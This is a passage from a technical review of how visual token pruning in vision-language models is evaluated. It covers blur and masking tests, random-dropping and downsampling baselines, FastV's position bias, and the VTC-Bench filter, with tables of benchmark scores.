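With a black image, the models fall to about chance on POPE and MME. On A-OKVQA they still score 38–51%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so language priors help there. With only a quarter of the picture visible, the models keep 56–65% of the accuracy that the image adds. Heavy noise does more harm on POPE, where Gemma-3-12B falls to 54% and Qwen3-VL-32B to 60%.

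Part of this resilience comes from the half of POPE's questions that are about absent objects, because "no" stays correct for those however much of the picture is blacked out. Lan and colleagues repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option and reported the two kinds of question separately. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose "unknown". With three quarters of the picture covered, its accuracy fell from 96% to 95% on absent objects and from 92% to 61% on present ones. The overall score of 78% averages the two, so it doesn't show the loss of about a third on present objects. Some of those objects must have been in the covered area, where "no" is a reasonable answer that POPE counts as an error.

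Most models rarely chose the "unknown" option, which Lan and colleagues take as a sign that models express uncertainty poorly. But "no" is a defensible answer to a question about a black picture. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B were exceptions. They chose "unknown" for about 80% of questions when the picture was 75% noise, so their low scores in the ordinary test may come from having to guess.

Noise did less harm when the models described pictures freely. On AMBER, a benchmark that checks which objects a description mentions, Qwen3-VL-4B covered 52.3% of the annotated content with clean images and 52.8% with 75% noise. The same noise lowered its POPE accuracy from 95% to 65%. This may be because a model can focus its description on whatever is still recognisable.

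LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about 3% on POPE when three quarters of its visual tokens were deleted, but 18 percentage points when three quarters of the picture was blacked out. Qwen3-VL-4B showed almost the same gap. Lan and colleagues describe the two experiments as qualitatively similar, but the size of the gap matters for pruning. The 3% loss doesn't show that the model could answer from any quarter of the picture. Random deletion leaves tokens from all over the picture, so most objects keep a few, while a large black area hides whole objects. The encoder also mixes information across patches, so a surviving token may describe something in a deleted patch, which can't happen if the patch was black from the start. Blacking out small scattered patches in the positions of the deleted tokens would help to separate these two causes of the gap.

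### Objects that are no longer there

Damaging the whole image doesn't show whether a model relies on the object a question names, so Lan and colleagues altered only that object, using POPE questions whose correct answer is "yes". GPT-5 identified the object from the question, and two other programs located it and traced its outline. In one version, the researchers blacked out the pixels inside the outline. In another, they blacked out the rectangular box around the object. In a third, an image-editing model replaced the object with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of questions to which each model still answered "yes".

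| Model | Original | Outline black | Box black | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | Not reported |

Blacking out the pixels inside the outline had the smallest effect, but it leaves a silhouette, and a giraffe is still recognisable from its silhouette. Blacking out the box removes the silhouette and some of the surroundings, and it lowered the "yes" rate further in every model.

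Even when an object is covered, the rest of the scene is visual evidence. From a picture of a laid table with a black rectangle beside the plate, a model can reasonably infer that there is a fork. That inference depends on the picture, so it isn't a language prior. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) tested how context affects models by putting objects into scenes where they did or did not belong. A fitting scene helped models identify the object and made them less sensitive to noise placed over it, while an unfitting scene distracted them.

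Wrong answers are harder to excuse when the object has been swapped for another, because the replacement is visible. The correct answer is always "no", yet the six models answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" to only 4% of questions about absent objects on unedited pictures, but to 63% after the swap. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, answered "yes" 84% of the time with the box covered but 34% with another object in view, so many of its earlier answers were probably inferences about the hidden area. The swap test used only 117 pictures, so each rate could be off by eight or nine points.

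*BEAF* (2024) had already used the same idea, removing objects from pictures and comparing a model's answers before and after. Its "true understanding" measure gives credit only when both answers are correct, and a separate measure, "stubbornness", concerns answers that don't change. But an edit doesn't always require a new answer, and the scoring in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accounts for this. If an edit removes the main evidence for an answer, the answer should change. If other valid evidence remains, the model may keep its answer but should stop citing the removed evidence in its explanation.

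### Weaker support for the same answer

A "yes" rate records only the model's final choice. Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the model favoured that choice, using the decision margin:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model's reply starts with "yes" and with "no". "Yes" is more probable when the margin is positive, and "no" is more probable when it is negative. A margin of 4.56, the average for the original pictures, means that "yes" is about 96 times as probable as "no".

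| Picture | Mean margin | Odds of "yes" to "no" at that margin | Mean probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 | 0.93 |
| Outline black | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Box black | 1.14 | 3 to 1 | 0.61 |
| Object swapped | 1.05 | 3 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Completely black | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.47 |

Blacking out the object's pixels cut the odds of "yes" by about 90%, but the typical answer was still "yes". The score changes only when the answer flips between "yes" and "no". The edit lowered support for "yes" on 86% of questions but changed the answer on far fewer.

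Pruning could weaken the support for an answer in the same way. Two pruned models might both retain 99% of their accuracy on POPE while one is much closer to changing its answers than the other, and reporting only accuracy would hide this difference. A model with less evidence ought to be less certain, so a smaller margin isn't necessarily a fault. Some of the drop may also come from how unusual a black patch looks, which an experimenter could check by covering an unrelated part of the picture.

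### Answers that stay the same at every level of blur

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tracked three models' individual answers on 12 benchmarks while making the images progressively blurrier. They used eight levels of Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The first level is the original image. The last uses an averaging window of 61 by 61 pixels, which makes the outlines of objects indistinguishable.

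An answer counts as unchanged at a given level of blur only if it matches the original answer at that level and every lower one. If a model answers A, A, A, C, C, A, C, A as the blur increases, its answer counts as unchanged only for the first three levels, even though the last answer matches the first. This rule excludes most lucky matches. A model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would match its original answer half the time at any one level, but less than 1% of the time at all seven blurred levels.

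| Model | Same answer at strongest blur | Same answer at every level | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy of unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.2% | 32.2% | −22.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 28.7% | −28.4 points | +3.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 57.6% | 48.1% | −12.4 points | +0.9 points |

These figures are averages over the 12 benchmarks. The proportion of unchanged answers was particularly high on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, and substantial on MMMU. On RePOPE, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct. Those answers can make up at most about 61% of the benchmark, because a larger share would by itself put overall accuracy above 56.8%.

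The 93.3% accuracy of the unchanged answers shows that the benchmark rewards answers that don't respond to blur, but it doesn't measure how well the model reads blurred pictures. If a model gives the same answer to the clear and the blurred picture, both answers are right or both are wrong, so blur can't lower the accuracy of a fixed set of unchanged answers. The accuracy can change only when questions leave the set because their answers changed. Questions with large, obvious objects are likely to stay in the set, as are questions whose usual answer happens to be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the accuracy together with the share of answers that stayed the same.

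On yes-or-no questions about objects, a sensible model could produce much the same result. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions about objects that are present and 50 about objects that are absent. With clear pictures, a model gets 46 of the first group and 47 of the second right. With blurred pictures, it detects no objects and always answers "no". Its answer stays the same on the 51 questions where it had already said "no", 47 of them correctly and four wrongly. So 92% of the unchanged answers are correct, while overall accuracy drops to 50%. Lan and colleagues found that most models answer "no" to nearly everything when the picture is black. The consecutive-agreement rule doesn't exclude such default answers, which probably explains much of the RePOPE result.

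Of the three models, LLaVA-1.6-7B lost the least accuracy under blur and kept the most answers, but Zhou and colleagues note that it may make less use of visual detail in the first place. The same may be true of a model that loses little accuracy when its tokens are pruned.

An unchanged answer also does not show where the answer came from. Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B how much more one ferry charged than another to carry a car. On a clearer version of the picture, the model gave the fares as $4 and $2. On a heavily blurred version, it assumed fares of $5 and $3, which still gave the correct difference of $2. In another example, the model kept answering that some cows were eating hay, first citing what it could see and later what cows usually eat. An early version of the paper treated unchanged answers as a lower bound on reliance on language priors. The current version treats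 them more cautiously, as evidence that the model did not fully use the detail that blur removed. The cautious interpretation is better because a blurred picture may still contain enough coarse content for an answer.

A changed answer does not prove that the model needed the lost detail, either. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) altered pictures without removing anything, for example by enlarging them or adding white space around them. Adding white space on all sides reduced models' accuracy by up to 10%, and adding it so that the picture became unusually long or wide reduced accuracy by 5–18%. Such changes move the boundaries between patches and the positions of tokens, which is enough to change some answers. A few of the answers that changed under mild blur may have done so for similar reasons, so consecutive agreement probably understates how many answers did not depend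 on the lost detail.

### Questions that need the lost detail

Blur has a much larger effect on questions about small things. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) degraded images for four tasks: reading text, searching high-resolution images, recognising attributes and reading values from charts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to chance when the blur was strong enough or large parts of the image were hidden. These questions are harder to answer without a clear image than a question such as whether a street contains a car.

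The severity of a blur also depends on the task, since the same blur can make a line of print unreadable but leave a bus recognisable. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore blurs striped patterns in proportion to stripe width and expresses the loss of resolution in text as a smaller font size. It then divides a model's accuracy above chance on degraded images by its accuracy above chance on clean ones. This ratio resembles floor-corrected retention, but it subtracts chance instead of the blind score, so any help from language priors still counts as retained ability.

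The same damage to the same images can sharply lower accuracy on one task and barely affect another. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual tokens covering an object with an average visual token, then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around the object or choose its position relative to another object, such as left or right. Replacing about 4% of the tokens lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 19.6% on drawing the box, but only from 96.1% to 94.8% on relative position. When the replaced area extended one token further into the surroundings, accuracy on relative position fell to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when the same number of tokens was replaced at random. The tokens at the object's edge and just outside it apparently carry some of the information about where it is. The patch of average tokens may also mark the object's location, a clue that pruning would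 not leave.

The position questions alone would make the object's tokens look almost redundant. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model adds little support for that conclusion. Its accuracy on relative position hardly changed when tokens were replaced, but it was only 24.8% beforehand, which is what guessing among four options would give, so it had little room to fall.

A detail can also be present in the tokens without affecting the answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers about the colour, material and shape of objects. They trained a small classifier to detect whether a model's internal vectors contained the evidence for the right answer. They estimate that it was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Deleting the tokens that hold this evidence would not lower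 the score, because the model already got those questions wrong. The tokens would therefore look redundant even if no others held the same information.

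## Random dropping, pooling and low-resolution images compared with pruning methods

Pruning methods differ mainly in how they choose which tokens to keep. The simplest test of whether that choice matters is to compare a method with a baseline that ignores image content, such as keeping tokens at random. If the baseline scores as well as the method on a benchmark, the method's way of choosing tokens doesn't improve results on that benchmark. This doesn't show that the deleted tokens are redundant, since the benchmark's questions may need only coarse image content.

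### Why random dropping can work

A calculation in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* helps to explain why chance does so well. Suppose an image has M visual tokens, N of which would each be enough to answer the question, and random pruning keeps B tokens. The probability that at least one useful token survives is

p = 1 − choose(M − N, B) / choose(M, B)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Take LLaVA-1.5, with 576 tokens, and keep 64 of them. If the question is about an object that covers 20 tokens, at least one of them survives 91% of the time. With five useful tokens this falls to 45%, and with one to 11%. A perfect selection method would always keep a useful token, so it could gain at most 9 percentage points over chance on the large object but 89 on the smallest. Real questions often need several tokens at once, which makes the formula only a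 rough guide.

The same paper measured how often random pruning succeeds. It took the questions that a model answered correctly with all its visual tokens, then pruned the tokens at random ten times for each question. With 64 tokens kept, the model still answered over 80% of these questions in MMBench, POPE and MME correctly in at least eight of the ten trials. In TextVQA, it answered 48% of them correctly in at most three trials. Even a good selection method therefore has little room to beat random pruning on the first three benchmarks.

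A pruning method may also tie with a random baseline because it selects tokens badly. A good selection might score higher on the same benchmark.

### Random dropping and pooling on LLaVA-1.5

Wen and colleagues compared two simple baselines with FastV and SparseVLM on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One baseline kept random visual tokens. The other, pooling, divided the grid of visual tokens into small square windows and kept one token per window, so two-by-two windows leave a quarter of the tokens. Like FastV, SparseVLM ranks visual tokens by attention, but it uses the attention they receive from the words most relevant to the picture, and it prunes at four layers instead of one.

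The table shows scores at a pruning ratio of 75%. Its last two columns give average retained accuracy over eight benchmarks, which also include MME, TextVQA and the Chinese version of MMBench.

| Method | GQA | MMBench | POPE | ScienceQA | VizWiz | Average, 75% pruned | Average, 88.9% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 61.9 | 64.7 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 50.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Pooling | 59.1 | 62.5 | 81.4 | 69.1 | 51.9 | 96.4% | 87.6% |
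| Random | 59.0 | 62.2 | 79.4 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| SparseVLM | 55.1 | 59.5 | 77.6 | 69.3 | 51.4 | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV, windowed | 59.2 | 59.3 | 80.3 | 66.4 | 50.3 | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 56.5 | 59.3 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 51.3 | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| FastV, reversed | 49.9 | 36.9 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 48.4 | 70.8% | 61.8% |

At 75%, each baseline beat both FastV and SparseVLM on six of the eight benchmarks, all except ScienceQA and TextVQA. On TextVQA, SparseVLM scored 54.9 and FastV 53.6, compared with 51.7 for random dropping, so selecting tokens helped somewhat when the model had to read text in the image.

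Pooling depends partly on the content of the tokens. Wen and colleagues call it average pooling, but their published algorithm keeps the token with the largest vector in each window and deletes the others. It also runs at the second layer of the language model, after the tokens have begun to exchange information. Random dropping doesn't favor large vectors, yet it did nearly as well as pooling with 75% of tokens removed and better with 88.9% removed.

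Language priors can't explain the success of random dropping, because the model was using the image and a random subset of tokens gave it most of what it needed. When a random quarter of the tokens is kept, floor-corrected retention is 94% on MMBench, 88% on GQA and 84% on POPE, using *MMTok*'s blind scores for the same model as the floor. FastV's figures are 88%, 78% and 66%.

### Keeping the worst tokens on purpose

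The reversed version of FastV keeps the tokens with the least attention and deletes the rest. It is a useful control because a benchmark whose scores barely drop under it is a poor test of how well a method selects tokens. VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken, is close to being such a benchmark. Reversed FastV scored 48.4 on it, against 50.0 with every token. Across all the methods and both pruning ratios, VizWiz scores ranged only from 48.4 to 51.9, and most were at or above the full model's score. One likely reason is that "unanswerable" is the correct reply to some VizWiz questions, and a model given less visual information may give that reply more often.

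On ScienceQA, reversed FastV scored 60.9, which is 88% of the full score but below the 63.5 the model scored without the image.

The result is different on MMBench, where reversed FastV scored 36.9, far below the 62.2 of random tokens. So it does matter on MMBench which tokens are kept, at least in that a bad enough choice greatly lowers the score. But FastV's own choice scored no better there than evenly scattered tokens.

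### Position bias

To find the reason, Wen and colleagues examined the positions of the tokens that FastV keeps. The visual tokens enter the language model row by row, from the top of the picture to the bottom. In 8,910 samples from POPE, tokens near the end of this sequence received much more attention than the others, and FastV kept them far more often. Because of this position bias, FastV tends to keep the bottom of the picture and delete the top, whatever the picture shows. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report in *LLMC+* that the visual tokens closest to the text tend to receive more attention inside the language model.

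To test whether position bias was the cause, Wen and colleagues divided the grid into windows and made FastV keep a fixed number of tokens in each, so that attention only affected which tokens were kept within a window. This raised average retained accuracy from 89.8% to 93.2% at a pruning ratio of 75%, and from 78.2% to 87.2% at a ratio of 88.9%. Position bias apparently caused about two thirds of FastV's deficit against random dropping at the lower ratio, and over four fifths at the higher one.

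The windowed version of FastV still did slightly worse than random dropping at both ratios. Once the tokens were evenly spread, picking the most attended ones in each window was on average no better than picking at random. On TextVQA, the windows lowered FastV's score at the 75% ratio from 53.6 to 50.8. Text often fills a small part of a photograph, and a rule that spreads tokens evenly can't concentrate them there.

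Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning methods should aim for spatial uniformity. Some later methods are designed to do this. *S²Prune* (2026), for instance, divides a 24-by-24 grid of tokens into 16 to 81 regions, depending on how many tokens it will keep. Others try to correct the bias in attention scores. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) tests a correction on six attention-based methods. In *LearnPruner*, Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026) found that text-to-image attention in the middle layers of the language model is robust to the bias and can guide pruning well. The bias is therefore a stronger argument against ranking tokens early in the language model than against using attention at all.

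### Newer methods and other set-ups

How poorly FastV scores also depends on the layer where it prunes. Lv and colleagues applied it at the fifth layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and it kept 88.3% of the model's accuracy at a pruning ratio of 88.9%, averaged over seven benchmarks. On the same benchmarks, Wen and colleagues' scores work out to 80.0% for FastV and 90.0% for randomly selected tokens. Pruning later brings FastV close to random selection, but it also saves less computation and lets more layers process all the visual tokens.

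In Lv and colleagues' tests, DART, which deletes tokens that duplicate others, kept 95.5% at that ratio. DivPrune, which keeps tokens that differ as much as possible, kept 94.7%. Both are higher than Wen and colleagues' 90.0% for random dropping, though the comparison is loose because the figures come from two papers. So the claim that random dropping beats pruning methods applies mainly to early methods that rank tokens by attention.

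DART looks weaker when compared with other methods within one study. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) pruned two thirds of the visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and averaged the scores over ten benchmarks. The full model scored 64.1. FastV and DART both scored 57.8, barely above random dropping, which scored 57.4 when tokens were dropped before the language model and 57.6 when they were dropped inside it. DivPrune scored 60.0, but about 40% of its lead over random dropping came from a single text-reading benchmark. Even that kind of advantage may disappear in the language model's deep layers, since *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) found that no tested method beat random pruning there in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

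Accuracy can also hide the damage from pruning, because it combines answers that pruning spoils with answers it happens to correct. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* counts the two separately. On Qwen3-VL-8B with a fifth of the tokens kept, corrections (7.76%) nearly cancelled losses (8.85%). Many corrections don't depend on the image. Of the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong before pruning but right in all five random prunings, it also answered about 45% correctly without the image when 196 tokens were kept, and 76% when 16 were kept.

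The pruning methods compare better with random dropping when the paper counts only answers that were right before pruning. With 64 tokens kept, LLaVA-1.5 preserved 79.9% of its right answers under random dropping and between 83.1% and 93.3% under the eight pruning methods. Even FastV, the lowest of the eight, beat random dropping on this measure, although its retained accuracy was 76.5% against 85.5% for random dropping. FastV's two figures are hard to reconcile because, if every answer is either right or wrong, retained accuracy can't be lower than the share of right answers preserved. Wrong answers that become right after pruning can only raise it. Part of the explanation may be that retained accuracy used each benchmark's own metric, and metrics such as POPE's F1 weight some errors more heavily than others. Whether FastV really beats random dropping here will stay unclear until both measures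 are scored in the same way.

### Shrinking the picture instead

Downsampling, or shrinking the image before the encoder sees it, is an even simpler way to save tokens. It works only on models that accept pictures of different sizes, because a model like LLaVA-1.5 would enlarge the small picture again and produce the usual 576 tokens. Liao and colleagues therefore used Qwen2-VL-7B. To give each pruning method and the downsampled model equal numbers of tokens, they used the rule

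1/D² = 1 − C

where D is the factor by which each side of the picture shrinks and C is the pruning ratio. Halving both sides leaves a quarter of the area and so a quarter of the tokens, which corresponds to a pruning ratio of 75%. The other ratios they tested correspond to factors of 3, 4, 5 and 10.

The table compares downsampling with FastV, DART, PruMerge+ and VisionZip by average retained accuracy over eight benchmarks. VisionZip prunes and merges the encoder's output before it enters the language model.

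| Tokens removed | Downsampling | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| 88.89% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| 93.75% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% | 63.2% |
| 96% | 66.4% | 54.5% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 58.3% |
| 99% | 55.4% | 38.0% | 47.3% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

Downsampling had the best average at every reduction ratio. On MMBench, with 93.75% of the tokens removed, it scored 66.4, while FastV, the best pruning method, scored 57.1. With 1% of the tokens left, downsampling scored 51.6 and VisionZip, the next best method, scored 40.5, compared with 78.9 for the full model. If FastV's 23.9 at that ratio again stands in for the score without the image, downsampling kept about half of what the full image adds.

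The comparison at 99% reduction may not be equal. Liao and colleagues set Qwen2-VL's minimum image size to 3,136 pixels, or four tokens. An average MMStar image, at roughly 500 by 385 pixels, produces about 250 tokens, so pruning 99% of them leaves two or three. On images of this size, the downsampled model probably had more tokens than the pruned ones. At 75% reduction, the minimum size hardly matters.

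The averages also include two benchmarks of text and charts, where the results vary widely. On the six general benchmarks alone, at 75%, downsampling kept 94.7% and the pruning methods kept 90.2–91.7%, a smaller lead than in the full averages. On POPE, VisionZip and PruMerge+ scored about one point higher than downsampling. All the results come from single runs, so differences of that size may be noise.

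Liao and colleagues infer that a large share of the questions need only coarse image content. The models' high scores with small images support this directly. *Disagree to Prune* (2026) reports a similar result for another model family, InternVL3. Given only a 256-token thumbnail, these models lost much of their score on text-rich benchmarks but scored nearly as well as with the full input on most others.

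It is less clear that downsampling wins because the benchmarks fail to reward selection, since some of its lead may reflect damage done by pruning. Qwen2-VL routinely handles small images, but its training included nothing like a token sequence with gaps. Each token of a small image also summarises a larger area, so the model gets a blurry view of the whole image instead of the sharp fragments that pruning leaves. Random dropping is the cleaner baseline in this respect because it leaves gaps too.

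Downsampling is also faster, since the encoder has less to process. In Liao and colleagues' rough timings over all eight benchmarks, the full model took 30,566 seconds, downsampling with a quarter of the tokens took 17,452, and DART, also with a quarter of the tokens, took 25,200.

### Sorting questions with a small picture

Liao and colleagues went on to use downsampling as a filter, which they call VTC-Bench. It turns any existing benchmark into a harder one in three steps:

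1. Run Qwen2-VL-7B on the original pictures and drop every question it gets wrong.
2. Run it again on the downsampled pictures. Questions it now gets wrong form the "difficult" group, and questions it still gets right form the "simple" group.
3. Score each pruning method on the difficult group.

The groups depend on how much the images are shrunk, so each pruning ratio has its own set of difficult questions. The table shows average accuracy over the eight benchmarks at two of these ratios.

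| Method | Difficult, 75% | Simple, 75% | Difficult, 93.75% | Simple, 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| FastV | 51.1 | 85.3 | 30.0 | 77.0 |
| VisionZip | 49.8 | 87.2 | 35.4 | 73.4 |
| PruMerge+ | 50.7 | 84.6 | 35.6 | 70.2 |
| DART | 53.6 | 85.5 | 35.5 | 75.6 |

The procedure doesn't force a pruned model to fail where a downsampled one fails, yet all four pruning methods scored 32 to 37 points lower on the difficult group with 75% of the tokens pruned. The questions a model can't answer from a small image are also the ones that pruning puts at risk, and an ordinary benchmark dilutes them with questions a model can answer from almost any quarter of the tokens.

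The filter also makes it easier to compare pruning methods, because none of the four was used to sort the questions. On GQA at a pruning ratio of 96%, VisionZip scored 0.3 points higher than FastV on the whole benchmark and 9.0 points higher on the difficult group. Sorting questions by how often the model still answers them correctly after random pruning has a similar effect. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, the gap between the best and worst pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5 grew from 6.9 points on the easiest questions to 27.6 on the hardest.

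We only partly know what makes a question difficult. Liao and colleagues checked the brightness, contrast, colourfulness, entropy and size of the images in MMStar and POPE, and found no significant difference between the difficult and simple groups. In the examples they looked at, difficult questions tended to require several details, such as finding the wettest month on a rainfall chart or counting the kinds of fruit in a bowl. Simple questions involved larger shapes or a comparison of two values. But the difficult group must also contain questions that the full model got right only narrowly or by guessing. Almost any disturbance could change those answers, even if they don't depend on fine detail.

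### Whether selection wins on hard questions

Liao and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the filter. They write that the trend reverses on the difficult group, and that the advanced methods are "not only effective but necessary" for truly challenging questions. The scores can't support this, because downsampling gets zero on the difficult group by definition, so any method that answers even one question correctly will beat it there. Similarly, downsampling beats every other method on the simple group because it gets 100 there by definition.

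Suppose the full model gets 100 questions right. The downsampled model gets 90 of these right, so the difficult group is the other 10. A pruned model gets 5 of the difficult questions and 77 of the 90 simple ones right, close to the rates in the table, for a total of 82. On the difficult group, it beats the downsampled model by 50% to zero. If we instead keep only the 18 questions that the pruned model got wrong, the downsampled model gets 13 of them right and wins by 72% to zero. Either method looks better when the comparison includes only questions the other got wrong.

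Neither result alone is a fair comparison of the methods, but the two results can be compared with each other. Let *p* be the number of questions that only the pruned model gets right, *d* the number that only the downsampled model gets right, and *b* the number that both get wrong. The pruned model scores p/(p + b) on downsampling's failures, and the downsampled model scores d/(d + b) on pruning's. The second score is higher whenever d is larger than p, meaning that the downsampled model gets more of the 100 questions right. Testing each method on the other's failures would therefore favour whichever method was already ahead on those questions, which was probably downsampling on most of the general benchmarks. A better design would keep every question that *either* method gets wrong. This would remove the easy questions and widen the gap between the methods without changing their order.

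Guessing makes the reversal look even larger. With 99% of the tokens removed, PruMerge+ scored 52.6% on POPE's difficult questions and 49.7% on the simple ones. Both scores are close to chance, but the first counts as a 52.6-point lead because downsampling scored zero on the difficult questions. With 96% of the tokens removed, FastV scored only 35.6% on the difficult questions, which is below chance, possibly because it fell back on the same default answer that the downsampled model had wrongly given.

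Liao and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness, that a single model decides which questions are difficult. They also tested pruned versions of LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the groups that Qwen2-VL-7B had defined. At a pruning ratio of 75%, FastV, VisionZip and PruMerge+ scored 68–74% on MMBench's difficult questions, against 42–51% when the same methods pruned Qwen2-VL. Many of the questions were evidently hard for Qwen2-VL in particular. *MiCo* (2026) nonetheless applies the same groups unchanged to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One benefit is that a downsampled Qwen2.5-VL-7B would no longer be certain to score zero on the difficult questions.

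*Separating Action Allocation from Image Matching in Visual Token Routing* (Wang and Wang, 2026) compared downsampling with DivPrune on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about a quarter of the tokens. It selected hard questions by finding those that the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed with other compression methods, so neither downsampling nor DivPrune would score zero by definition. Over all 1,000 TextVQA images, downsampling scored 5.2 points lower than DivPrune. It scored 12.6 points higher on the 91 images where the smaller model had failed with a pruning method called VisPruner, but 31.3 points lower on the 75 where the smaller model had failed with CARES, which chooses a resolution for each image.

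Changing how hard questions were selected changed which method won, even when one model selected the questions and another answered them. Selecting questions that pruning got wrong put DivPrune at a disadvantage, and selecting those that resizing got wrong did the same to downsampling. The corresponding shifts on GQA and ChartQA were smaller and could be due to chance. CARES also compresses some images more than others, so part of the shift on TextVQA may come from how much it shrank them.

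## A controlled test of whether early layers save the discarded information

FastV tends to keep tokens from the bottom of a picture and delete those from the top, yet many of its scores barely fall. One possible reason is that the first layers of the language model copy the important information into other tokens before FastV deletes anything. Endo and colleagues tested this by deleting the same tokens before the first layer, so that the model could not copy information from them, and the scores hardly changed.

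### Losses on twelve benchmarks

Endo and colleagues used a model that joins the image encoder SigLIP to the language model Llama 2 7B. They pruned it with FastV after layer 3 and tested it on twelve benchmarks. Four of these test grounding, or drawing a box around a described object. The table shows scores at a pruning ratio of 75%, with the loss as a share of the unpruned model's score.

| Benchmark | Task | All tokens | 75% pruned | Loss |
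|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | Spatial relations, true or false | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.1% |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 54.3 | 52.4 | 3.5% |
| TallyQA | Counting | 59.3 | 57.1 | 3.7% |
| POPE | Presence of objects | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.8% |
| VizWiz | Photographs by blind people | 59.3 | 56.3 | 5.1% |
| GQA | Everyday scenes | 63.3 | 58.4 | 7.7% |
| VQA v2 | General questions | 78.9 | 72.7 | 7.9% |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 54.9 | 31.8 | 42.0% |
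| OCID-Ref | Grounding in cluttered scenes | 40.7 | 5.7 | 86.0% |
| RefCOCO | Grounding | 60.9 | 6.7 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCO+ | Grounding, by appearance | 55.0 | 6.1 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCOg | Grounding, long descriptions | 56.3 | 5.1 | 91.0% |

The model lost less than 8% of its score on seven benchmarks and nearly all of it on the four grounding benchmarks. The TextVQA loss is larger than most pruning papers report, partly because Endo and colleagues left the machine-read text out of the prompt. VSR's unchanged score is weak evidence, since guessing would score about 50 and the full model scored only 13 points higher.

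Grounding scores fell roughly linearly as the pruning ratio rose, and deleting half of the tokens reduced the average score by 45%. This is odd, because a model shouldn't need every patch of background to draw a box around a cup. If FastV had deleted the background first, scores would have held steady at low pruning ratios and collapsed only at higher ones. The linear decline suggests that FastV was deleting the objects too.

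### Why FastV keeps the bottom of the picture

At the 75% ratio, the tokens FastV kept were on average 80.7% of the way down the image. An even spread would average 50%, and keeping only the bottom quarter would average 87.5%, so FastV was close to cropping the image to its bottom quarter.

Wen and colleagues had found the same bias in LLaVA-1.5. Endo and colleagues attribute it to rotary position encoding, which is how Llama 2 keeps track of word order. This encoding treats each vector as a set of pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. Before normalisation, the attention score between a text token at position m and a visual token at position n is then proportional to

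Σ aᵢ cos((m − n)θᵢ + φᵢ)

where θᵢ is the rotation speed of pair i, and aᵢ and φᵢ depend on what the two tokens contain. The positions enter only through the distance m − n. When two tokens are close together, the cosines of well-matched vectors tend to be in step and add up to a large score. As the distance grows, the fast pairs fall out of step and cancel, so scores tend to shrink.

This suits text, where nearby words usually matter more. But FastV ranks visual tokens by how much attention the last text token gives them, and the top of the picture is furthest from that token, so it tends to score low whatever it shows.

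To check this, Endo and colleagues left the rotation out when ranking the tokens and changed nothing else. This correction, which their full method FEATHER builds on, raised the average grounding score from 5.9 to 16.7. But the unpruned model scored 53.2, so position bias is only part of the problem. Attention at layer 3 may also be a poor guide to which tokens matter. When Endo and colleagues pruned after later layers, the bias weakened and the remaining tokens were more concentrated around the object in the question.

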